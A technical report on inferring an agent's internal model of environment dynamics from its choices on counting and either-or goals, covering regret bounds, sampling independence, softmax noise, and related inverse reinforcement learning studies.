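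The calculation also depends on the samples being independent. *Tight Bounds for Noisy Computation of High-Influence Functions, Connectivity, and Threshold* (2025) describes the usual model of noisy queries, in which the searcher may repeat a query and each repetition has independent noise. A regret bound constrains only the agent's chance of success in a single run, so it doesn't guarantee that separate runs are independent.

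A program that draws its random numbers from a fixed seed is the extreme case. The robot may be equally likely to err under any newly drawn seed, but once the seed is set, it gives the same answer to the same query every time, so all 67 samples agree and give no more information than one. *Accelerated Algorithms for Stochastic Monotone Inclusions with Fixed Queries* (2026) uses the same fact in a proof about noisy binary search, where rereading an answer adds no information. If the robot errs as often as the regret bound allows and each query has its own fixed answer, the chance that all six queries outside the widened band come out right is only 44% (calculated here), compared with the guaranteed 95%.

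Weaker dependence between answers also makes repeating a query less informative. If every pair of answers to the same query has a correlation of 0.1, then 67 answers determine the robot's preference about as well as nine independent ones would, and no number of them would do better than ten independent ones (calculated here). Such a correlation could arise if the robot's choices depended on something that changes slowly, such as its battery level.

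An observer can test whether the samples are independent by collecting them in batches at different times. If the share of "at most k" varies more between batches than independent choices would allow, the samples are not independent. The test cannot detect a seed that stays fixed throughout, because every batch then looks the same. *Learning with Comparison Feedback* (2021) studies a related search without assuming that the samples are random. But if an agent's answers never vary, even a method that tolerates any sequence of answers has only one answer to work with.

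Repeating a query is also a problem if the agent remembers earlier queries. A goal-conditioned policy depends on the history, which then includes those queries, so the 30th repetition is a different situation from the first. A regret bound that covers only fresh starts does not apply to it. The agent might repeat its first answer for consistency or alternate between the two branches. It might also notice that every trial ends after one move, in which case its choice does not affect whether it achieves anything and it has no reason to choose well.

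Some kinds of memory in the robot would help the observer, who cannot assume the robot has them. A robot that kept count of its answers and took the better branch in exactly seven out of every ten trials would reveal its preference in ten samples. A robot allowed to finish its attempts could learn from them and choose better later, but its early and late answers would then come from different policies, and pooling them would make the result less clear.

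If the agent is a computer program, the observer can often deal with both problems by restoring the same saved copy before every sample and giving it a new random seed. A clean restart may be impossible if the agent is an online service that keeps records of its users or a robot that learns as it runs. The observer could then put the same query once to each of many separate copies of the agent, if the copies do not share a memory or a seed.

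## An agent judged by its average regret

A single mistake can break a worst-case regret bound. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, an observer can give an agent about two million counting goals of 1,000 attempts each, one for each combination of the 2,000 transitions and 1,001 values of k. Suppose the agent answers all but one perfectly, and on that one it picks a branch that cannot succeed. Its worst-case regret is then 1. The error bound for deterministic agents has 1 − δ in the denominator, so this mistake makes the error bound infinite, even though the observer can still estimate almost every transition probability precisely from the other answers.

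Real agents are likely to have such goals. Lu and colleagues proved that a suboptimal deterministic agent that looks only at the current state breaks any regret bound once the goals are deep enough. Every agent that Richens and colleagues trained in their experiment failed some goals completely, so they also measured *average regret*, the shortfall averaged over a set of goals. The agent with one mistake has an average regret of about one in two million.

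Theorem 1 of Nayebi shows that low average regret is enough to recover the transition probabilities approximately, even if the agent randomizes. The guarantee limits the mean error over all transitions, but not the error on any particular one.

### Adding up the answers

Let q_k be the probability that the agent picks "at most k", so that it picks "more than k" with probability 1 − q_k. The observer reads these probabilities for every k from 0 to n, adds them up and calculates

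p̂ = (1/n) × [(1 − q₀) + (1 − q₁) + … + (1 − q_n) − 1/2].

If the result is below 0 or above 1, the observer replaces it with 0 or 1.

A perfect agent picks "more than k" when k is below the median count and "at most k" otherwise, so its sum is the median. For the robot with p = 0.35 and 1,000 attempts, the sum is 350 and the estimate is 0.3495 (calculated here). If the agent is completely wrong at one threshold, the sum changes by 1 and the estimate by 0.001. The estimator needs an answer at every threshold, so it takes 1,001 queries per transition, while binary search takes ten.

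Write δ̄ for the average regret, with equal weight on every transition and every k. Nayebi's theorem states that the mean error over all transitions is at most

t/√n + δ̄/c + O(1/n),

where

c = 4γ/(1 + 2γ) and t = √((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)).

The number γ can be anything between 0 and 1/2. It plays no part in the queries or the estimate, so the observer can choose whichever value gives the tightest bound. (It is a different quantity from the majority margin used for sampled choices, which had the same symbol.)

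With δ̄ = 0.05, γ = 0.25 and n = 1,000, c is 2/3 and t is √3. The two main terms are 0.055 and 0.075, so the mean error is at most about 0.13. The smaller terms in the proof add roughly 0.004 (calculated here).

### Where the two terms come from

Nayebi's proof splits the thresholds into two groups, according to whether m is below γ. As before, the better branch succeeds with probability 1/2 + m. When m is below γ, the branches are nearly tied and regret hardly limits the agent's choice, so the proof assumes that the agent gets all of these thresholds wrong.

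The Chebyshev inequality limits how many thresholds can be near-ties. When a threshold is more than t standard deviations from the mean count, the better branch succeeds with probability at least t²/(1 + t²). Setting this equal to 1/2 + γ and solving gives the formula for t. All near-ties therefore lie within t standard deviations of the mean, so there are at most 2t√(np(1 − p)) + 2 of them. Dividing by n and using p(1 − p) ≤ 1/4 gives the term t/√n.

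At the other thresholds, by the wrong-choice identity, the probability of picking the worse branch is at most the regret at that threshold divided by c. Adding up these probabilities and averaging gives at most δ̄/c.

As in the earlier cases, the Chebyshev bound is loose. For the robot with p = 0.35, n = 1,000 and γ = 0.25, it allows up to 54 near-ties, but only 20 thresholds qualify, from k = 340 to k = 359 (calculated here).

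A larger γ puts more thresholds in the unprotected group but gives a tighter limit on the rest. In the example, the best γ is about 0.28, which lowers the bound only from 0.130 to 0.129. For longer goals, the best γ moves towards 1/2, where c approaches 1. With a million attempts, the bound falls to about 0.057, but it never falls below δ̄, which is 0.05 in this example, however long the goals are. These figures were calculated for this report.

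Nayebi also gives a tighter bound, in which the first term is 2t times the mean of √(p(1 − p)/n) over all transitions, so impossible and certain transitions add nothing to that term. In a corridor where both buttons work 35% of the time, 30 of the 50 transition probabilities are zero, and the bound in the example falls from 0.13 to about 0.10 (calculated here).

### An average that is too easy to meet

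An agent that knows nothing about its environment can look competent when its regret is averaged over every transition, because most transitions in a large environment are rare or impossible. For example, suppose an agent picks "at most k" on every counting goal, whatever the environment. For a transition with probability p, it is wrong only at thresholds below the median, which are roughly a fraction p of all thresholds.

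This agent's average regret is always below 1/|S| (derived here). When the agent is wrong at threshold k, its regret is at most P(X > k). These probabilities add up to np over all k, so its average regret on one transition is below p. The probabilities of the |S| possible next states add up to 1, so their mean is 1/|S|.

In the five-state corridor this limit is 0.2, so an agent with an average regret of 0.05 must know something about the buttons. In an environment with 20 states the limit is 0.05, and an agent can stay below it without knowing anything. An observer who guessed zero for every transition, without querying the agent, would have a mean error of exactly 0.05 there. Nayebi's bound of 0.13 is worse than that guess in any environment with more than seven states. The theorem is informative in a large environment only if the average regret is well below 1/|S|.

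The average also doesn't show which transitions the agent gets wrong. With 2,000 transitions, an agent with δ̄ = 0.05 may be perfect on 1,900 and wrong at every threshold on the other 100. If those 100 transitions are all impossible and the agent acts as if they were certain, the estimator returns 1 for each. The mean error is then 0.05 for goals of any length, so the lower limit on the bound cannot be improved (derived here).

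Limiting the average regret for each transition separately avoids both problems. Nayebi's proof bounds the error on each transition by that transition's own regret before taking the mean, so this stricter condition bounds the error in every entry in the table. An agent that ignores its environment cannot meet the condition if the limit is much below one half. Its average regret is the mean of 1 − q_k for an impossible transition and roughly the mean of q_k for a transition that is certain. The two means add up to 1, so at least one is one half or more (argument made here).

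### Frequent small errors and rare complete failures

Longer goals do not remove the effect of a constant error rate. Suppose the robot picks the worse branch 10% of the time at every threshold. With p = 0.35 and 1,000 attempts, it picks "more than k" with probability 0.9 at the 350 thresholds below the median and with probability 0.1 at the other 651. These probabilities sum to 315 + 65.1 = 380.1, so the estimate is 0.38 instead of the true 0.35 (calculated here).

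For long goals and an error rate w, the estimate approaches

p + w(1 − 2p).

The errors pull every estimate towards one half. An impossible transition is estimated at 0.10 and a certain one at 0.90, while p = 0.5 is unaffected. The estimate for the robot stays at 0.38 even when the number of attempts increases from 1,000 to a million.

The majority switch point is still correct. The robot picks "more than k" 90% of the time up to k = 349 and "at most k" 90% of the time from k = 350, so the observer estimates 350/1,000 = 0.35. The robot's regret is at most 0.1 on every goal, which meets Cifuentes's condition that a randomizing agent's worst-case regret be below one half. The error of the switch point therefore goes to zero as the goals get longer.

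A rare but complete failure has the opposite effect. Suppose a second robot is perfect except at k = 499, where it always picks "more than 499". Binary search begins there, so it then checks only higher thresholds. The robot picks "at most k" at all of them, and the search ends with an estimate of 0.50. The summed estimator gives 0.3505.

An observer who can see the action probabilities can guard against both kinds of error by querying every threshold and counting those at which the agent favours "more than k". This replaces each probability in the sum with 0 or 1, which removes the effect of the steady 10% error rate. A failure at one threshold still changes the count by only 1. The guarantee weakens from δ̄/c to 2δ̄/c, because a wrong-choice probability of one half is now enough to make the answer at a threshold completely wrong (derived here).

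The table compares the three methods for p = 0.35 and n = 1,000, with visible action probabilities (all calculated here).

| Agent | Sum of probabilities | Binary search on the favoured branch | Count of favoured branches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never errs | 0.3495 | 0.350 | 0.3495 |
| Errs 10% of the time at every k | 0.3796 | 0.350 | 0.3495 |
| Always errs at k = 499, and nowhere else | 0.3505 | 0.500 | 0.3505 |

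An observer can sometimes detect a steady error rate without knowing p. The true probabilities of all the next states from one state and action add up to 1. For an agent with error rate w, the summed estimates add up to about

1 + w(|S| − 2).

In the corridor, the estimates sum to 1.3 for the robot that errs 10% of the time, and with 20 states they would sum to 2.8. Dividing every estimate by 1.3 would change 0.38 to 0.29, which is further from the true value. But if the error rate w is the same everywhere, the excess of 0.3 over 1 implies that w = 0.1, and solving for p gives (0.38 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.35 (derived here). This correction requires assuming a uniform error rate, which a low average regret does not guarantee.

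### Single samples can be enough

An observer who sees only the agent's choices can estimate each q_k by repeating the query. Getting an accurate value at every threshold would take many samples, but the estimator uses only the sum, where independent errors at different thresholds largely cancel.

With R samples at each of the n + 1 thresholds, the variance of the estimate is the sum of q_k(1 − q_k), divided by Rn². Each q_k(1 − q_k) is at most 1/4, so the standard error is at most about

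1/(2√(Rn)).

For n = 1,000 and one sample per threshold, this limit is 0.016. The variation is only 0.0095 for the robot that errs 10% of the time, because its choices are more predictable than coin tosses. Reducing the limit to 0.005 takes ten samples per threshold, or about 10,000 in all (calculated here). These figures describe only random variation around the estimator's value, which is about 0.38 for this robot.

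Sampling once at each threshold for all 2,000 transitions in the 20-state environment takes about two million observations of a first action. The majority vote needed a similar number, between one and three million, for an agent with a worst-case regret of 0.1. The vote is much more accurate for such an agent, but its guarantee no longer holds if the agent has even one hopeless goal among those the search tests.

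The number of samples does not have to grow with n either. The observer can draw thresholds at random and ask the agent about each one once. Multiplying the share of "more than k" answers by n + 1 then gives an estimate of the sum. With 1,000 random thresholds, the standard error is again at most 0.016, whether the goals allow a thousand attempts or a million (derived here). The agent answers "more than k" to each randomly drawn threshold with probability close to p̂.

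Repetition reduces the bias if the observer takes the majority choice at each threshold before adding up. For the robot that errs 10% of the time, the majority of five samples is wrong with probability 0.0086. The estimate then averages 0.352 instead of 0.380, but this takes 5,005 samples (calculated here). With one sample per threshold, the majority is that sample, so the bias remains.

The errors cancel only if the choices at different thresholds are independent. Suppose a program uses the same random number for every query in a run, and errs whenever that number is in the lowest tenth of its range. Nine times out of ten it answers every threshold correctly and the estimate is 0.35. Otherwise it answers every threshold wrongly and the estimate is 0.65. The average over many runs is still 0.38, but no single run gives that estimate.

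### The experiment with agents that failed completely

Richens and colleagues tested whether recovery still works when the worst-case assumption fails badly. In the environment with 20 states and 5 actions, they trained ten agents at each of 11 training lengths, from 500 to 10,000 steps. Using two-run goals at ten depths from 10 to 600, they recorded the regret on each goal and the error in the recovered probabilities.

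Every agent had a regret of 1 on some goals, at every depth and every training length. These failures are less serious than they sound, because a small error in an agent's beliefs can cause an almost complete failure on a two-run goal. Suppose p is 0.35 and an agent believes it is 0.30. If the agent can bet on either 30 successes in a row or 100 failures in a row, it chooses the failures, although the successes are about 100,000 times as likely. Its regret is 0.99999, but an observer who recovers its belief is wrong about p by only 0.05 (calculated here).

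The recovered probabilities were much more accurate than you would expect from a regret of 1. The table gives the published mean errors for five of the training lengths. The last column is this report's rough calculation of the expected error in the agent's own model.

| Training steps | Visits per state and action | Error at depth 10 | Error at depth 100 | Error at depth 600 | Expected error of the agent's model |
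| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 5 | 0.171 | 0.156 | 0.155 | 0.131 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.137 | 0.106 | 0.104 | 0.097 |
| 2,000 | 20 | 0.111 | 0.074 | 0.072 | 0.070 |
| 5,000 | 50 | 0.082 | 0.046 | 0.044 | 0.045 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.066 | 0.032 | 0.031 | 0.032 |

More training lowered the error at depth 600 from 0.155 to 0.031, but increasing the depth beyond 100 hardly changed the error.

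The last column gives the error expected if each agent estimated p by counting outcomes. If each of five outcomes has probability 0.2, its observed share in 100 visits differs from 0.2 by 0.032 on average. The measured error was 0.031. The two errors agree closely for every training length except the shortest, where the random walk probably visited some pairs only once or twice. Such uneven visits make the average error larger than evenly spread visits would.

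This match supports the earlier explanation of the plateau, that the remaining error is in the agents' own models. At depth 600, the reading error for p = 0.2 is at most about 0.0014 (calculated here), far below the remaining error of 0.031. The error at that depth also shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of training steps, as an error from limited experience should. Twenty times as many steps should reduce such an error by a factor of 4.5, and the measured factor is five.

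The calculation also suggests that the researchers averaged the errors only over outcomes that can occur, although they describe the figure as a mean over all transitions. If the true and recovered probabilities each add up to 1, their mean difference over all 20 next states cannot exceed 0.1, but the published errors for short training are higher. Averaging only over outcomes that can occur would explain this, and would also prevent impossible transitions from lowering the average error.

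Richens and colleagues also report that the error falls like 1/√n, the same rate as in their worst-case theorem. Here n is the greatest depth at which an agent keeps its average regret at or below 0.04. The comparison is across agents with different amounts of training. Agents that manage deeper goals have more accurate models, so the recovered probabilities are also more accurate. This result does not mean that deeper goals keep improving the estimate for any one agent.

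Nayebi's theorem does not directly explain the result either. It covers counting goals and weights every threshold equally. The experiment used a different kind of goal and averaged regret only over the goals that came up during the search. In both, an agent can fail some goals completely and still reveal most of its environment's dynamics.

### The agent's beliefs and the true dynamics

Since the procedure returned the agents' own models, the experiment fits a variant of the theorem better than the theorem itself. In this variant, which Richens and colleagues describe briefly, regret is relative to the agent's internal model M:

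P_M(agent achieves g) ≥ (1 − δ) × (highest probability of achieving g under M).

Both probabilities are predictions of the agent's model M, so δ measures how badly the agent plans with that model. The usual error bound then limits the distance between the recovered probabilities and those in M.

The agents in the experiment planned deterministically with an explicit model, so they had zero regret on the choice between branches when judged by their own beliefs. Their worst-case regret in the real environment was 1. The total error in the recovered dynamics is at most the error in inferring the agent's model plus the error in the model itself.

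An agent that plans badly can mislead an observer about both its model and the environment. Suppose the robot correctly believes that p = 0.35 but makes a random planning mistake 10% of the time. The summed estimator then gives 0.38 instead of 0.35. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their method may underestimate the knowledge of an agent that plans poorly, and suggest that examining its internal activations might work in such cases.

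The variant resembles older representation theorems, such as Leonard Savage's, which assign beliefs and preferences to anyone whose choices satisfy certain axioms of rationality. Richens and colleagues argue that their assumption is weaker, because the agent only has to act fairly consistently with its model. They also warn against reading too much into beliefs that merely fit someone's behaviour. A model and a set of preferences may fit even an agent that acts entirely at random, but that wouldn't show that the agent had learned anything.

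Lu and colleagues prove a related theorem. If an agent's regret exceeds some limit on every goal in a set, they can construct another environment, with at least one different transition probability, in which the same policy stays within the limit on all of those goals. An observer who sees only the policy therefore cannot tell whether the agent is failing in the real environment or succeeding in the constructed one. They add that when an agent does badly, its behaviour does not reveal whether it has a wrong model or plans badly with a correct one.

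Their own experiment shows a similar levelling off. They trained ten agents on 4,000 steps each in a 20-state environment and used a uniform guess in an agent's model for any transition that agent had not seen. Over all the transitions they tested, the mean error stayed high as the goals grew deeper. It fell only for transitions that passed a certification test, which required the true p to lie within a range implied by the agent's answers. The test removes many of the worst errors by construction, so selection explains part of the improvement.

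The locations of the errors mattered in practice. In a maze with 625 states, Lu and colleagues placed a key and a door at certified transitions, and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed the test. The agent regularly found the key and unlocked the door, but often got stuck in loops on the way to the pen and paper. The average error across the maze would not have predicted which task would fail.

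All of these agents had an explicit model for the observer to recover. Letcher and colleagues later tested agents without one, but extracted the dynamics from Q-values instead of choices. They trained agents in Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, to reach four target positions. The agents that earned higher returns had more accurate implicit models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between return and model error. This supports the idea that more competent agents have more knowledge of the dynamics, even without an explicit model.

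In a second test, Letcher and colleagues trained two agents in MountainCar, where an underpowered car has to climb a hill. One agent learned to reach certain positions and the other to reach certain speeds. The models extracted from them were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. The models may share an error because the agents learned in similar ways, in which case the extraction did return something like their beliefs. The extraction method could also have introduced the same error into both. Neither agent had an explicit model to check against, so this comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

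## An agent whose noise follows a known formula

A regret bound limits only how much value an agent loses through errors, while many models of choice also specify the pattern of those errors. In the most common model, an agent errs often when two options are nearly equal in value and rarely when one is much better. An observer who knows the exact relation between the difference in value and the error rate can treat each error as a measurement, and can recover p from goals with a single attempt.

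### Where the formula comes from

A *softmax agent* chooses between two options with log-odds of

log[P(first) / P(second)] = β × (value of first − value of second).

For an either-or goal, the value of a branch is its chance of success. The number β is the *inverse temperature*. At β = 0 the agent picks either branch with equal probability, and as β grows it comes closer to always taking the better one. At β = 5 it chooses certain success over certain failure about 149 times in 150 (calculated here).

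The rule goes back to the choice axiom in psychologist R. Duncan Luce's 1959 book *Individual Choice Behavior*, according to a biography by the operations research society INFORMS. In Luce's theory, choices depend on the ratio of the options' strengths, so an option three times as strong as its rival is chosen three quarters of the time. Setting each strength to e raised to the power β × value gives the softmax formula. Luce's axiom also implies that the odds between two options do not depend on which other options are available. If an agent has five possible first actions, the observer can therefore ignore trials in which the first action belongs to neither branch.

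McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, brought such noise into game theory. In their model, players favour strategies with higher expected payoffs but don't always choose the best one, and they expect other players to do the same. With softmax errors, behaviour approaches a Nash equilibrium as the errors vanish. McKelvey and Palfrey fitted the model to several experimental datasets.

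*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains that economics and machine learning now use the same formula for different reasons. In machine learning, the agent itself randomizes, because its training rewards it for varied choices. Economists usually assume that people choose the best option, but that each option's value has a random part the researcher cannot see. *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (1977) shows that several distributions of this hidden part lead to Luce's rule with two options, but only one does with three.

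The observer needs to know the noise formula but not what causes the noise, unless the hidden influences on the agent's choices stay the same from one repetition to the next, which has the same effect as a fixed random seed.

### One attempt is enough

Suppose the robot in the corridor can open with right and then see one press of right from the middle succeed, or open with left and then see that press fail. The branches have values p and 1 − p, so if q is the probability that the robot bets on success,

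log[q / (1 − q)] = β(2p − 1).

Solving for p gives

p = 1/2 + log[q / (1 − q)] / (2β).

With β = 5 and p = 0.35, the log-odds are −1.5, so the robot bets on success with probability 0.182. An observer who knows β and can read that probability recovers p exactly from one query of depth 3.

A regret bound alone would leave much more uncertainty about p. This robot's regret on counting goals is never more than about 0.09. An observer who knew only that limit and saw the same probability of 0.182 could conclude only that p was between 0.34 and 0.53. Any β above zero keeps the agent's regret below one half, but at β = 0.1 the regret can reach 0.475, so close to one half that the bound is nearly useless. With the formula, the probability q still determines p exactly, even for that agent (all figures calculated here).

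If the observer sees only the robot's choices, it has to estimate q from samples. The share of bets on success in R samples has a variance of q(1 − q)/R. A small error in q changes the estimate of p by that error divided by 2βq(1 − q). A standard error of ε in p therefore takes about

R = 1 / (4β²ε²q(1 − q))

samples. For β = 5 and ε = 0.01, this is about 670.

Watching the robot press right and counting its moves would take 2,275 presses for the same accuracy (calculated here). As with the majority vote, the choices are more informative than the moves because the robot already knows p.

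### The most informative amount of noise

The table gives the number of samples needed for a standard error of 0.01 when p = 0.35. The last column is for a goal with two attempts, in which the robot bets on either no successes or at least one. All figures are this report's own calculations.

| β | Chance of betting on success, one attempt | Samples, one attempt | Samples, two attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
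| 1 | 0.43 | 10,200 | 6,000 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 2,700 | 1,500 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 670 | 270 |
| 8 | 0.083 | 510 | 130 |
| 20 | 0.0025 | 2,500 | 90 |
| 50 | 0.0000003 | 3.3 million | 1,400 |

When β is small, the robot chooses almost at random whatever p is, so each choice reveals little about p. The robot almost always bets on failure when β is large, and the observer has to wait for a rare bet on success. At β = 50, the robot bets on success about once in 3.3 million trials. After a thousand trials without such a bet, the observer can conclude only that p is below about 0.44.

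The one-attempt goal requires the fewest questions when β × |2p − 1| is about 2.4, which for the robot means β = 8. At this optimum, the agent takes the worse branch about one time in 12, whatever p is (derived here).

That optimum depends on the goal, not the agent, so the observer can make a precise agent informative again by offering it a choice between options with closer probabilities. With a single attempt, the probabilities are 0.65 and 0.35. With two attempts, "no successes" has probability 0.42 and "at least one" has 0.58. At β = 50, switching from one attempt to two reduces the number of samples needed from 3.3 million to 1,400.

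Longer goals allow even closer contests. For a counting goal, the log-odds of choosing "more than k" are

β × [1 − 2P(X ≤ k)],

where X is the binomial number of successes. With 100 attempts and k = 34, the robot's two branches succeed with probabilities 0.54 and 0.46. At β = 50, about 65 samples of this query give a standard error of 0.001. The observer first has to find a suitable k, which is easy because such a precise agent hardly ever errs far from the switch point.

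Longer goals also help when β is moderate. At β = 5, about 600 samples of the same query give a standard error of 0.001, whereas 670 samples of the one-attempt goal give 0.01. When the branches are nearly tied, the number of samples is roughly

2πp(1 − p) / (nβ²ε²).

Doubling the number of attempts therefore halves the number of samples, and doubling β cuts it to a quarter (derived here). An observer who can choose the goal always benefits from a more precise agent. However, this approach requires a stronger assumption, because the softmax formula must now hold for the agent's judgments about 100 attempts.

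Noise can even reveal rare transitions that a perfect agent's choices would not. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, which is either 0 or 0.001, and the agent bets on whether 100 attempts will produce no successes or at least one. A perfect agent bets on none in both cases. A softmax agent with β = 5 bets on at least one 0.67% of the time if p = 0 and 1.7% of the time if p = 0.001. With about 1,250 samples, an observer can tell the two cases apart with less than a 5% chance of error either way. But the observer has to know β accurately, because an agent with β = 4.05 and p = 0 would behave just like one with β = 5 and p = 0.001 (calculated here).

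### When β is wrong or unknown

If the observer uses a wrong value β′ in place of β, the one-attempt estimate settles at

1/2 + (β/β′) × (p − 1/2).

Overestimating β by 10% raises the robot's estimate from 0.35 to 0.364, and underestimating β by 10% lowers it to 0.333. The error is about 0.015 either way, and more samples do not reduce it (calculated here).

The same problem arises in inferring rewards. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that an expert whose inverse temperature differs from the assumed one behaves exactly like an expert with rescaled rewards, and that more demonstrations cannot remove this bias. In the corridor, the observer knows the rewards, so the wrong inverse temperature biases the estimate of p instead.

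A goal with one certain branch and one impossible branch reveals β. For example, the robot can bet on either "at most one success" or "more than one" in a single attempt. These bets are worth 1 and 0 whatever p is, so the log-odds of choosing the first are β.

Learning β is simple for an observer who can read the robot's choice probabilities, but one who sees only samples needs many of them, because the robot rarely makes the hopeless bet. At β = 5, learning β well enough to keep the resulting error in p to 0.01 takes about 1,350 samples, twice as many as estimating p takes. At β = 8, it takes about 10,500 (calculated here).

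The observer can avoid measuring β by comparing two goals (a method derived here). The log-odds of betting on success are β(2p − 1) with one attempt, and the log-odds of betting on at least one success in two attempts are β[1 − 2(1 − p)²]. Dividing the second by the first cancels β:

[1 − 2(1 − p)²] / (2p − 1).

For the robot, this ratio is −0.517. Together with the side the robot favours in the one-attempt goal, the ratio determines p. At β = 5, about 195 samples of each goal, or 390 in total, give a standard error of 0.01. The one-attempt goal alone needs 670 samples when β is known, because the robot's choices are less evenly split there than in the two-attempt goal.

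If the observer assumes too large a β, each goal's estimate of p moves towards the value at which its branches would be tied, which is 0.5 for one attempt and 0.293 for two. The robot's p lies between these values, so the one-attempt estimate is too high and the two-attempt estimate is too low. The estimates agree only when the observer assumes the right β. For other values of p, the observer can use the two thresholds on either side of the switch point in a longer counting goal.

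### When the formula itself is wrong

The noise may not follow the softmax formula. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proved that without further assumptions about the noise, quantal response can explain any pattern of behaviour in any normal-form game. Similarly, in the corridor, if the observer knows only that the robot is more likely to choose better branches, a robot that bets on success 18% of the time could have any p below one half.

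Suppose the hidden disturbances make the robot's choices follow a normal curve, but the observer assumes softmax noise with β = 5. This value correctly predicts how often the robot takes an impossible branch over a certain one. The one-attempt goal then gives an estimate of 0.379, when the true p is 0.35. Comparing two goals gives 0.349 (calculated here). The comparison is much less sensitive to the curve's shape because under any reasonable curve the robot chooses each option half the time at a tie, and the true p lies between two ties.

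The observer can also test the formula. Under softmax noise, the log-odds of choosing a certain branch over a successful attempt, plus the log-odds of choosing a successful attempt over an impossible branch, must equal the log-odds of choosing the certain branch over the impossible one. For the robot with β = 5, the sum is 3.25 + 1.75 = 5. If the noise followed the normal curve, the first two would add up to only 4.29 (calculated here). The test takes many samples because all three comparisons are lopsided, but it does not require knowing p.

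### What ordinary rewards identify

Most recorded behaviour does not come from counting goals. People and machines seek rewards, and an observer watches which actions they take. For a softmax agent, the log-odds between actions a and b in state s are

β × { r(s, a) − r(s, b) + D × Σ [P(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, b)] × V(s′) },

where r is the immediate reward, D is the discount on rewards one step later, V(s′) is the value of being in state s′, and the sum runs over all next states. The transition probabilities appear only as differences between the two actions.

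If the robot earns 1 for being one place further right at the next step and nothing otherwise, its log-odds of pressing right are β times the difference between the two buttons' chances of moving it there. An observer can therefore learn the size of this difference from a softmax agent, whereas a perfect agent's choices on such myopic goals show at most which button is better. But the observer learns only the difference, because chances of 0.35 and 0 lead to the same behaviour as chances of 0.60 and 0.25. Learning the level of p takes a different kind of goal, such as a counting goal.

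An, Hu and Xiao (2018) showed in *Dynamic Decisions under Subjective Expectations* that rewards over a longer period almost determine the levels. They considered people who make the same kind of choice every period until a known end, such as working until retirement. The researcher knows the discount and the distribution of the noise, but not the people's preferences or their beliefs about how their choices affect the future.

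If preferences and beliefs stay constant, a person's choice probabilities change only because the final period is getting closer. An and colleagues first subtract the log-odds in one period from those in the next, which removes the unknown immediate rewards. The result depends on the believed differences between actions and on how the value of each state changes over time. Combining several periods then eliminates those values too. With J states, the method needs 2J consecutive periods and outside knowledge of one belief about where a particular action leads from a particular state. Without that belief, the data give only differences between actions and between states. The survey *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) describes the result the same way and adds that without a final period, the method requires people to have correct beliefs about one of the state variables.

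Recovering beliefs this way takes far more data than doing so by setting suitable goals. An and colleagues simulated 2,500 people making two-way choices for six periods, or 15,000 choices. In one of their tests, the standard error on one believed probability was still 0.37. With the one-attempt goal, about 670 choices give a standard error of 0.01 in the example with β = 5. The comparison is not quite fair, because the economists also had to estimate preferences and could not choose which situations people faced, two difficulties that an observer who sets the goals avoids.

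Ignoring mistaken beliefs also leads to errors in estimated preferences. When An and colleagues simulated people with wrong beliefs but assumed that the beliefs were correct, the estimates were off by between 22% and 40%, and larger samples did not reduce the error.

They then applied the method to American survey data on 1,767 women aged 39 to 60, leaving out those with fewer than six years of records. Each household's income was low, medium or high, and each year the household decided whether the woman would work. In one comparison, the estimated believed probability of staying in the same income band was 55.6%, while the observed frequency was 92.1%. With correct beliefs, a low-income woman of 55 would have worked with probability 47.5% instead of 45.9%. The large errors in the simulations are a reason for caution about the believed probabilities, although many of these women had 15 or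 more years of records. The estimates also depend on the assumption that high-income households with a working wife predicted their income correctly.

Recent economic work often still takes beliefs as given. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025), for example, assumes that people expect the transitions found in the data, and infers their preferences and impatience. Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps project that fitted a 360-million-parameter model of travellers' route preferences to 110 million trips. They believe it is the largest published use of inverse reinforcement learning in a real setting. The project did not infer travellers' beliefs about the roads.

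### Inferring believed dynamics from recorded actions

Machine learning researchers have combined the softmax formula with recorded behaviour in two main ways. Herman and colleagues estimate rewards and dynamics together, choosing the pair that makes the whole record most likely, both the agent's actions and the transitions that followed. An action can therefore be evidence about a transition that never appears in the record. For example, if an agent keeps taking the long way round a forest, the shortcut through it is probably unreliable.

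The method was tested on a grid laid over a satellite image. On open ground, a move succeeded 80% of the time and otherwise slipped to one side. In the forest, it succeeded only 30% of the time. The method estimated the dynamics more accurately than counting the observed transitions, especially from few demonstrations.

The researchers simplified the task in two ways. All forest squares shared the same dynamics, as did all open squares, so the method had to fit only 45 transition parameters. They also assumed that the agent's beliefs were correct. Their general formulation represents beliefs and reality separately, but the experiment did not test whether the method could distinguish them.

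*Where Do You Think You're Going?* addresses that separation by inferring an agent's believed dynamics from its actions on tasks with known rewards. For each task, it fits a table or neural network of action values. These values must explain the agent's actions through the softmax formula and be consistent with a single set of believed dynamics shared by all tasks.

One task is not enough, because if a person is always trying to reach the same square, a model in which every action leads straight there explains any behaviour. Adding tasks with different targets rules out such models, since one action cannot lead straight to every target. The researchers also tried limiting the person's beliefs to outcomes that some action can really produce, which helped in some cases.

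In the first experiment, a simulated user moved around a seven-by-seven grid with scrambled controls, so the user might press left to go down. Any of the 49 squares could be the target, and the researchers recorded 1,000 demonstrations for each target they used. The recovered beliefs became more accurate as the number of targets grew. The beliefs were easier to recover when the controls were scrambled the same way everywhere than when the scrambling varied from square to square.

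In a second simulation, the user steered an object with momentum but believed that the arrow keys set its speed directly. The method correctly inferred that the user believed there was no inertia. It had to estimate only eight numbers and used 49,000 demonstrations to do so.

The researchers then asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The method used five unassisted attempts from each player at each of nine landing sites. In the fitted beliefs, the game ran more slowly than it really did, as if players underestimated gravity and the other forces.

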